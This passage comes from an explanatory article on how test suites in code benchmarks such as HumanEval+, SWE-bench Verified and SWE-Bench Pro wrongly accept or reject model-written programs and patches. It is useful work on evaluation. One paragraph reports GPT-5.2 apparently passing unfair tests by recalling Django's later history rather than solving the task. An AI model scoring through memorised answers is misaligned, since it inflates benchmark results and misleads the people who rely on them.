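| Same mutants | 11.4 | 136 | 9 |
| Same wrong programs | 13.8 | 129 | 16 |
| All three criteria | 16.1 | 128 | 17 |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 125 | 20 |

About 16 well-chosen tests caught 17 of the 20 programs. Choosing tests based on mistakes other models had made worked much better than choosing them based on the branches of the reference solution, presumably because different models make similar mistakes.

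The enlarged suite also changed some rankings. On the original suite, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama each solved 120 problems, and Phind-CodeLlama, also open, solved 117. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama solved 110, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 106 and ChatGPT 104. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* concludes that the small suite had ranked the models wrongly. The evidence is fairly weak, since WizardCoder-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by only two problems and neither change appears in the pass@1 scores from repeated random attempts. In those scores, Phind-CodeLlama is ahead of ChatGPT on both suites, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama is behind it on both, with 54.5% against 62.5% on HumanEval+.

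Current models solve nearly all the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* leaves both out for this reason. On harder problems, the number of tests still affects scores. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports that as the number of tests increased, scores fell for every model, including strong reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers have also used stronger suites to recheck repairs to whole repositories.

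### Errors in the reference solutions

Like TransCoder's test set, HumanEval contained faulty reference solutions. The EvalPlus researchers wrote new solutions, compared them with the originals, and found faults in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

Problem 124 asks whether a date is valid. The original solution's check for 30-day months rejects a date if `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for any day after the 30th, whatever the month. The solution therefore rejects 31 December 1999, and no original test revealed this. If EvalPlus had generated new tests with this solution as the reference, every correct program would have failed on the input 12-31-1999.

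*CodeContests+* (2025) found that CodeContests also had many incorrect test cases, and generated new ones. The paper compared the two datasets using 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. A version of CodeContests+ with a quarter as many tests as CodeContests judged these submissions more accurately.

### How many tests are enough?

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, answer this for a given collection of wrong programs. They arrange the results in a matrix with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and write 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. Their example has four programs and four tests:

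| | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | t₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none can be made by adding multiples of the others. Row w₃ repeats w₂, so it doesn't increase the rank. Of the remaining rows, only w₁ has a 1 under t₁, only w₂ under t₂ and only w₄ under t₄, so none can be made from the other two, and the rank is 3.

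A matrix has as many independent columns as independent rows. Tests t₁, t₂ and t₄ are independent, and t₃ is the sum of t₁ and t₂, so its results follow from theirs. Two programs that behave alike on t₁, t₂ and t₄ also behave alike on t₃, and a program that passes those three tests also passes t₃. These three tests are therefore enough to reject all four programs and to tell apart every pair that the full suite can tell apart.

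The rank is an upper limit, and fewer tests may be enough if the suite only has to reject wrong programs. In the example, t₃ and t₄ alone reject all four wrong programs. The calculation treats t₃ as redundant, but under all-or-nothing scoring it's the most useful test in the matrix because it rejects three of them.

The limit also holds only for the programs in the matrix. If someone submits a fifth wrong program that fails only t₃, the suite of t₁, t₂ and t₄ will accept it. Adding its row raises the rank to 4, and the guarantee then requires all four tests. A wrong program that passes every test can't enter the matrix, because the official suite counts it as correct. Such programs exist even where the official tests are good. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses a set of 1,046 contest submissions that passed the standard tests before other users found inputs that broke them. *CodeHacker* (2026)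 automates the search for such inputs.

In real contest data, Luo and colleagues found ranks mostly below 20, with some close to 30. They used the method to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for test generators that contains 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs. They first removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would catch them. For each problem, they then chose a number of wrong programs equal to the rank, keeping the overlap between the tests those programs fail as small as possible.

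The best combination of model and method rejected 63% of these programs. Such figures depend heavily on which wrong programs are used. On a sample of 100 problems, one method rejected nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection but only slightly more than half of those in TC-Bench, because the full collection contains many copies of the same easy mistakes. *AutoCode* (2025) reports that its generated tests accepted only 1.3% of the programs that official judges rejected. This doesn't contradict the 63%, because the method and the collection of wrong programs were both different.

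### Tests from verified programs

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) derives tests from programs proved to meet a formal specification. It collects 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a Rust program that the website's judge accepts. Each specification has a precondition, which defines valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines correct outputs. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, checks the proofs.

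Each problem has two suites. The positive suite pairs valid inputs with correct outputs. A language model writes an input generator and a proof that every input it produces satisfies the precondition, and the verified program supplies the outputs. The proof removes the need to filter out invalid inputs afterwards, as EvalPlus must. The positive suites contain 246.4 tests on average and execute 99.60% of the lines of the verified programs.

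The negative suite averages 2,254.7 tests per problem, each pairing a valid input with a wrong output. Some wrong outputs come from deliberately broken versions of the verified program and others from direct changes to the correct output. Xie and colleagues aimed for ten negative tests per positive test, but a YES-or-NO problem has only one wrong answer for each input.

The negative tests check whether a specification's postcondition is incomplete, meaning that it accepts a wrong output. LeetCode problem 34 asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent. The original postcondition also accepted −9 and −8, because it did not require a negative result to be −1. The verified program met this specification, so its proof could not reveal the error. The negative tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, and together with human review they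 led to corrections in 132 specifications, 13.1% of the total.

When a model writes a program from the problem description, only the positive suite grades it. The line coverage of the positive suites is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the suite chosen by branch coverage caught only 4 of GPT-4's 20 rejected programs on HumanEval. GPT-5.5 passed the positive suites on 97.51% of the problems. These problems are easier than a typical selection because Xie and colleagues left out those that Verus can't handle or that they couldn't verify in time. Leaving out the problems Verus can't handle was enough to raise the share of easy problems among the LeetCode candidates from 25.8% to 40.2%.

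## 2023–2026: repository repairs that pass their tests and are wrong

### Two lists of tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on changing large existing programs, which is how programmers spend much of their time. Its 2,294 tasks come from real changes to 12 popular Python projects. For each task, the model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request from GitHub, a code-sharing website) and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines. It must then write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. Most later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers checked, or SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300.

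The tests come from the projects themselves. Behind every task is a pull request, a proposed change that the project's developers accepted. It resolved the issue and also changed some test files. Jimenez and colleagues ran those files before and after applying the human fix and sorted the tests by their two results:

| Before the human fix | After the human fix | Role in grading |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | fail-to-pass list: must pass |
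| passes | passes | pass-to-pass list: must still pass |
| fails | fails | none |
| passes | fails | none |

A task needs at least one fail-to-pass test. The median task has one, along with 51 pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that the human fix introduced, because a model could not guess its name.

The task seaborn-3010 shows how the grading works. Seaborn is a plotting library, and the issue asks for its PolyFit function, which fits a polynomial curve to data, to handle missing values. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe a patch for this task from IBM's SWE-1.0, a coding agent (a system in which a language model searches and edits files in several steps). The grader treats the patch like this:

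1. It restores the project to its state before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the developers' new tests. One of them gives PolyFit data with missing values in both x and y.
3. It applies the agent's patch. This one removes the missing values from x and y separately, and raises an error if the two columns then differ in length.
4. It runs the test files that the pull request changed and saves the output as a log.
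5. A log reader, a small program written for that project, extracts each test's name and result from the log.
6. It looks up every test on the two lists and accepts the patch if all of them passed. A test that is missing from the log counts as failed.

Some patches fail at step 3 because they don't fit the code. In 2023, only 43% of the patches from Claude 2, an Anthropic model, could be applied, and the model resolved just under 2% of the issues.

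Without the fail-to-pass list, the grader would accept an empty patch, which passes every pass-to-pass test by definition. The pass-to-pass tests guard against a patch that handles missing values but breaks the curve for complete data. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that all-or-nothing scoring counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt without a valid patch equally as failures.

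IBM's patch passed both lists of tests but is wrong. If only x has missing values, the columns end up with different lengths and PolyFit stops with an error, whereas the human fix works. Neither list included a test for this case.

### Running all of a project's tests

People who read accepted patches by hand found early on that some were wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that Aleithan and colleagues analysed 251 patches from a GPT-4-based agent in 2024 and found that 12.75% had passed the tests but were wrong.

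SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so it can accept a patch that breaks something a test elsewhere in the project would have caught. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the test files in each project on the accepted patches of three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. They looked for tests that passed with the human fix but failed with the tool's patch, ignoring tests of coding conventions, such as one that checks for spaces at the ends of lines.

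Some tests pass or fail at random, for example because they depend on timing, and this matters more when a grader runs thousands of them. If a project had 5,000 tests and each failed at random once in 100,000 runs, about 5% of correct patches would fail at least one test (1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰). To filter out such tests, Wang and colleagues took every test that had shown a difference and ran it 20 more times with the human fix.

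| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed when all tests ran | Tasks resolved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% → 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% → 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% → 49.2% |

On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, and the share of tasks resolved fell by 4.5 percentage points. For example, CodeStory's patch for django-13279 changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format. It passed the selected tests but failed a test of the existing decoding function in another file, which suggests the function could not read the new encoding.

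These rejections are hard to dispute because the project's own developers wrote the tests and the human fix passes them. A simple remedy is for a benchmark to run all the tests except the few that check only formatting.

### Comparing a patch with the human fix

To find wrong patches that pass even the full set of tests, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which searches for inputs on which an accepted patch and the human fix behave differently:

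1. It runs the project's tests and records the chain of function calls from each test to the code that either patch changed.
2. It selects up to 10 functions that the tests call directly, preferring those with the shortest route to the changed code.
3. For each function, it asks GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for 10 test files that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test if all 20 runs pass with one patch and at least one run fails with the other.

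Step 4 doesn't fully exclude random failures. A test that fails 5% of the time with either patch has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, so it has a 46% chance of meeting the condition. Wang and colleagues report no such test among those they later examined by hand, so the problem was probably rare.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 accepted patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not necessarily an error. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

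CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714 is one of the wrong ones. SymPy, an algebra system, wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off. The patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. This removes the error, but SymPy then accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates, which the human fix still rejects. Half of the 22 wrong patches broke existing behaviour like this, and another 6 fixed the issue only for some inputs.

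Matplotlib-25311 is one of the undecided cases. A user could not save a figure because its canvas cannot be written to a file. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is loaded again, while the human fix keeps it accessible. The issue does not specify which behavior is correct.

If 22 wrong patches in 77 is typical, about 74 of the 260 were wrong. Another 23 patches failed the project's own tests but showed no difference in PatchDiff. Counting both groups, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the accepted patches were wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by 6.4 points on average (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. More tests would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from vague issues.

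### New tests and a repaired log reader

EvalPlus could strengthen a HumanEval suite by adding test inputs for a function. A new test for a whole project also has to go into a suitable file and import the right parts of the code. UTBoost gives the issue, the original tests and a list of the project's files to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model narrows down the place for a new test, from file to function to line, and then writes the test. If an accepted patch and the human fix give different results on the new test, two researchers read the tests and patches to decide whether the old tests were too weak.

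Yu, Zhu and colleagues used this method to find 36 tasks with weak tests. Lite contains 23 of them and Verified contains 26, so 13 are in both. For these tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 accepted patches (28.4%) in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in Verified. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because they leave out the accepted patches for all other tasks.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found errors in the log readers. In the log for django-13710, one test's name is on one line, and the next line has its description, "Regression for #9362", followed by "ok". The log reader recorded the description as the test's name, so the pass-to-pass list contains the description as an entry.

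The log reader also produced the lists, so a wrong test name does no harm if the reader makes the same mistake every time. But if it overlooks a test or gives two tests the same name, the grader can accept a patch that fails one of them. The grader can also wrongly reject a patch, because a stray message in the log could hide a test that passed, and a missing test counts as failed.

The lists contained such errors for 164 of the 300 tasks in Lite and 271 of the 500 in Verified. After the researchers repaired the log readers and corrected the lists, 64 accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified failed. These repairs and the new tests together exposed 176 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 169 in Verified, or 345 in total. The new tests had caught 170 of these in Lite and 92 in Verified, and the repaired log readers exposed the other 6 in Lite and 77 in Verified.

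*SWE-Factory* (2025), a tool that builds similar benchmarks automatically, uses the exit code instead of reading logs. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and the tool treats zero as a pass and anything else as a fail. This method is simpler and harder to get wrong, but it gives only one result for the whole run, without identifying which tests failed.

The corrections changed the rank of 18 of 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of 45 on the Verified leaderboard (24.4%). Amazon Q Developer Agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. It lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. Some rank changes reflect very small score differences. Solver and MarsCode Agent had both scored 50.0%, then swapped places with 49.2% and 49.4%, a difference of one task.

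### Coverage gaps and semantic blind spots

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the same researchers, reached a much higher figure. It distinguishes coverage gaps in a test suite, where no test runs some of the code relevant to the fix, from semantic blind spots, where tests run the code but only in ways that don't reveal a mistake.

The issue in the task django-10973 asks for Django to pass a password to the command-line program of PostgreSQL, a database system, through an environment variable, a named value that one program passes to another. Python accepts only strings in environment variables, so the human fix converts the password with `str()`. The original test runs the relevant line, but its password, "secret", is already a string, so the test passes with or without the conversion. Twenty-five accepted patches left out the conversion. A new test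 with a password that isn't a string, such as a whole number, rejects all 25.

SWE-ABS looks for coverage gaps first. GPT-5 writes tests based on the issue, the human fix and the original tests, then revises any that depend on details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Code analysis finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 then writes more tests for any of these lines that the tests don't run.

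To find gaps in the tests, GPT-5 then writes mutants, which are versions of the human fix meant to be subtly wrong while still passing the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the human fix. If a wrong mutant also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it. If the tests reject a mutant that behaves correctly, GPT-5 loosens them.

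Yu, Cao and colleagues regraded 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first to fifth place. The new leader was live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 65.4%. On average, agents lost 14.56 points.

At least one accepted patch failed the new tests on 251 of the 500 tasks. The simplest step, having GPT-5 write tests at the start, accounted for 190 of these tasks. The search for coverage gaps added 8, and the mutants added 53. The small gain from coverage fits the result from HumanEval, where tests selected by branch coverage caught few of the wrong programs.

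SWE-ABS's tests changed the rank of all 30 agents, but many agents' scores are so close together that even small changes in score can change many ranks. UTBoost's tests lowered the same agents' scores by only 0.7 points on average and still changed 24 ranks. The rank correlation between the old and new order, which is 1 if the order stays the same, is a better measure of how much the ranking changed. It was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with SWE-ABS's.

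Yu, Cao and colleagues also tried the method on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in four programming languages on which the best agent had scored 45.89%. Scores fell by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than on Verified, so a hard benchmark can still have weak tests.

### Program variants and three conditions

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for weak tests without using any agent's patches. Its tool, PROBE, makes variants of the human fix, which play the same role as SWE-ABS's mutants. Some come from 32 fixed rules, such as changing `==` to `!=` or replacing a condition with False. GPT-5 mini writes others to imitate mistakes a developer might plausibly make. PROBE filters out variants that seem equivalent to the human fix, then runs the original tests on the rest. Any variant that passes indicates a possible gap in the tests.

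The issue in django-11276 requires changing the output format of `escape()`. Another function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that format before it processes web addresses, so the human fix updates both. TRAE's patch updated only `escape()`, and it passed because the original test checked only `escape()`. PROBE altered the `urlize()` part of the human fix, and this variant also passed, which revealed that the test didn't cover `urlize()`. The new test runs the two functions one after the other and checks the final web address. It rejects both the variant and TRAE's patch.

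Each new test has to meet three conditions:

1. It passes with the human fix.
2. It fails on at least one variant that passed all the original tests.
3. It does not depend on how the human fix is written. PROBE rewrites the human fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and the test must pass on every rewritten version. GPT-5 mini also screens out tests that check implementation details.

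The last condition removed 23% of the candidate tests. It protects against tests that depend on how the code is written, but less well against tests that are too strict about what the code does. The rewritten versions all behave exactly like the human fix, so they all pass a test that requires the human fix's choice on an unspecified point. Only the screening by GPT-5 mini could remove such a test.

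For 385 of the 500 tasks in Verified (77%), at least one variant passed all the original tests. Some of these variants may be harmless, so this figure probably overstates the number of weak suites. PROBE produced 1,014 tests that met all three conditions, spread across 211 tasks. On these tasks, the original tests ran an average of 40.8% of the lines of code around the fix, and the enlarged suites ran 51.6%.

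Li, Xu and colleagues regraded the top 10 agents with publicly available patches. The new tests rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of those accepted, and scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The researchers repeated the whole process twice with newly written tests, which rejected 353 and 312 patches, so the result does not depend much on one set of answers from the model. They read 66 of the rejected patches and concluded that they were wrong, although the paper mentions one ambiguous case.

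### Why the error rates differ

Yu, Cao and colleagues regraded five of the same agents as Li, Xu and colleagues, and these agents started from the same scores in both studies. Both groups also tried UTBoost for comparison, and Li, Xu and colleagues ran it again with GPT-5 mini to produce new tests. The table shows the percentage of Verified tasks resolved.

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost | UTBoost with GPT-5 mini | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
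|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |
| Average drop | – | 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 14.4 |

The average drop ranges from 0.8 to 14.4 points for the same agents, so most of the variation must come from the new tests. UTBoost's effect tripled with GPT-5 mini, so the model that writes the tests matters. The two strongest suites also rank the five agents differently. TRAE is first under PROBE but third under SWE-ABS.

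The choice of patches also affects the rate. Yu, Zhu and colleagues used patches on the leaderboard in December 2024 to search for weak tests, and found 26 tasks in Verified that had them. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied UTBoost to patches from the 30 leading agents a year later, it rejected 105 patches, which covered only 10 tasks. Newer agents may make mistakes that tests based on earlier agents' mistakes don't catch.

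The studies also differ in what they count as wrong. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if it clearly conflicted with the issue or broke existing behaviour, and left two thirds of their sample undecided. SWE-ABS and PROBE reject a patch if it fails a test that the human fix passes. Both include steps meant to remove overly strict tests, but neither has an "undecided" category. *Probe to Generate* cites the 29.6% from Wang and colleagues as the share of incorrect patches, but it is the share that behaved differently from the human fix.

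For SWE-bench Verified, the most reliable of these figures is the 7.8% that failed the developers' own tests, although it covers only three tools from before 2026. The 19.78% from SWE-ABS depends on the assumption that its generated tests are fair.

### How a strengthened suite can be wrong

Yu, Cao and colleagues tested that assumption by reading the new tests for all 500 tasks. For 53 tasks, the tests required something specific to the human fix, despite the steps meant to prevent this. The researchers corrected these tests by hand, and the 2,184 rejections include those from the corrected tests. The 53 tasks account for almost a quarter of the rejections. Without them, the number falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of the accepted patches.

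Even the password test is debatable. The issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, asks for a different way of passing the password and does not mention non-string passwords. The requirement to accept them comes from the human fix. Someone who thinks Django need not accept an integer as a password would call the 25 rejections false rejects.

All the methods that generate tests use the human fix as their reference solution, so they inherit any quirks it has. In two of the 77 cases Wang and colleagues read, the patch differed from the human fix only because the human fix included a change unrelated to the issue. A correct patch would fail a test for that change.

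Two strengthened suites may also reject different patches. PROBE rejected 329 and the new run of UTBoost rejected 129, but only 14 patches were in both groups. Probably each suite misses errors that the other catches and some of the rejections are false, but the overlap alone is not enough to determine how much each explains the difference.

Audits have found that the original tests also reject some correct repairs. The regrading could not correct those rejections because it covered only patches that SWE-bench had already accepted.

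## 2024–2026: tests that reject correct programs

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, which is rarely the only one that would have resolved the issue. These tests reject correct programs when they require a name, message or design that the task description doesn't mention.

In the SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they are missing something. Making the argument work would be a natural fix, but it would fail the test, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints. The test requires a warning that the argument is unused and will be removed, and the warning must match wording that the developers settled on in a pull request discussion the model never sees.

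Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a similar case in Django. The issue for django-16667 describes a date selector that crashes when it receives a very large year. The test requires the result "0-0-0" for such a date. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, also stops the crash but fails the test.

A test can also encode a bug. One task in SWE-Bench Pro comes from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, and involves an operator that checks whether a value is absent from a list. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test requires false. The developers' first version of the operator returned the opposite of the correct result. They later fixed it, but the benchmark's tests come from the earlier version.

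Some tests expire. The code page for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* mentions the removal of outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025.

### More suites, more false rejects

Adding suites makes this problem worse if a program has to pass all of them. Suppose each suite rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 20% of wrong ones, and the suites err independently. With two suites, the false-reject rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% and the false-accept rate falls to 0.2² = 4%. With five suites, the false-reject rate is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% and the false-accept rate is 0.2⁵ = 0.03%.

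If a model writes 80 correct and 20 wrong programs, the expected results are:

| Suites | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 4.0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 72.2 | 0.8 | 73.0% |
| 5 | 61.9 | 0.0 | 61.9% |

With one suite, the score is exactly right because four false accepts cancel four false rejects. With five suites, almost every accepted program is correct, but the score is 18 points too low.

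Real suites are not independent. If all five are based on the same human fix, they probably reject many of the same correct programs, which keeps the combined rate closer to 5%. The combined rate can't exceed 25%, the sum of the five rates.

### How people screened SWE-bench

To remove unfair tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 random tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and whether its fail-to-pass tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

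At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks because of these objections and other problems. It then chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour. These 500 became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. It probably removed some fair tasks too, as OpenAI acknowledges. If each of the three developers independently objected to 10% of fair tasks, together they would remove 27% of them (1 − 0.9³).

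Some unfair tasks remained in Verified. In June 2025, Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5–10% of the whole set was flawed.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher figure from a larger audit, which covered 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

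The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of the 138:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the implementation ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention ("wide" tests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are narrow. The task is to make pyreverse, which draws diagrams of Python programs, read type hints. The tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the human fix introduced and the issue never mentions. If a model gives its function any other name, the patch fails because the tests can't import `get_annotation`. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one.

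The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. The human fix resolved three separate issues in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the model receives the description of only one. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are about 16% of the 500. OpenAI says that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown puts 75 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark, in the two categories that clearly mean this. The true share could be higher, because the tests for the 362 unaudited tasks accept o3's solutions but may reject other correct ones.

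A model can also pass unfair tests by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that it had seen the project's later history in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of both the unfair tests and the memorization.

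### Checking the whole of Verified

Aggarwal and Hu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge all 500 tasks. The models received the task description and the tests, but not the human fix, and judged whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models judged that some correct solution would fail.

On tasks whose quality was already known from human reviews or agents' results, this method found 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%). The 30 leading agents solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

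Low scores on flagged tasks could mean that the tests are unfair or that the judges flag harder tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of such patches passed. Loosening can let patches through even when the original tests seemed fair, so some of the 61% are probably wrong too.

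If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. The largest gain is almost as large as the average loss of 14.56 points that SWE-ABS found by adding stricter tests. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches may largely cancel out in an agent's total score, even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

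### SWE-Bench Pro and its requirements

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more information to prevent false rejects. Each task has a rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements based on the tests and, where relevant, the names of the classes and functions that the tests use. Reviewers also removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant. The benchmark, from Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public.

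In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In one review of these, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

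The 30% includes tasks whose tests check too little, so it is not a false-reject rate. This was the most common fault the engineers reported for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Without these tasks, the engineers' total falls to roughly 25% and the agents' to roughly 23%, so most of the difference between the two reviews comes from weak tests. The remaining faults are overly strict tests, descriptions that omit a requirement and descriptions that mislead the model. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in the result. It also reviewed none of the 445 tasks that its filter had passed.

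The makers' later count is similar. In October 2026 a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI, including one of the lead developers of the original benchmark, released a revised version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. In 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions didn't state, and in another 15 they contradicted the instructions. Together these make up 21% of the public set. The largest group, with 247 tasks, had faults in the grading software or environment rather than unfair tests, and for most of these the team changed only files such as the scripts that run the tests.

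In one such task, from the security scanner vuls, the original instructions were to use the name of an application's folder if no other name was available. Two agents did this and reported "Sample.app". The test accepts only "Sample", because the human-written fix removes the ".app" ending, a step that the revised instructions include.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised set, so the tests now reject few of its solutions. But Dan and colleagues had used the model's failures to find faulty tasks, so the tests may be less fair to models that solve the tasks differently.

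### How often reviewers agree

All these figures depend on someone's judgement that a test is unfair. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) measured how far two people agree on this. The benchmark contains 202 repair tasks in 13 less common programming languages, and a panel of language models checks its tasks for faults. To evaluate the panel, two engineers separately reviewed 65 tasks for tests that reject valid solutions or accept wrong ones, and had to justify every decision in writing.

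One engineer marked 44 tasks as problematic and the other marked 41, which looks like close agreement. But they gave the same answer on only 40 of the 65 tasks. The other numbers follow from these totals:

| | Engineer 2: problematic | Engineer 2: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1: problematic | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Engineer 1: acceptable | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Total | 41 | 24 | 65 |

Their raw agreement is 40/65, or 61.5%. Two people who both mark most tasks as problematic will often agree by chance, however, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

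$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the expected agreement is

$$p_e=\frac{44}{65}\cdot\frac{41}{65}+\frac{21}{65}\cdot\frac{24}{65}=54.6\%$$

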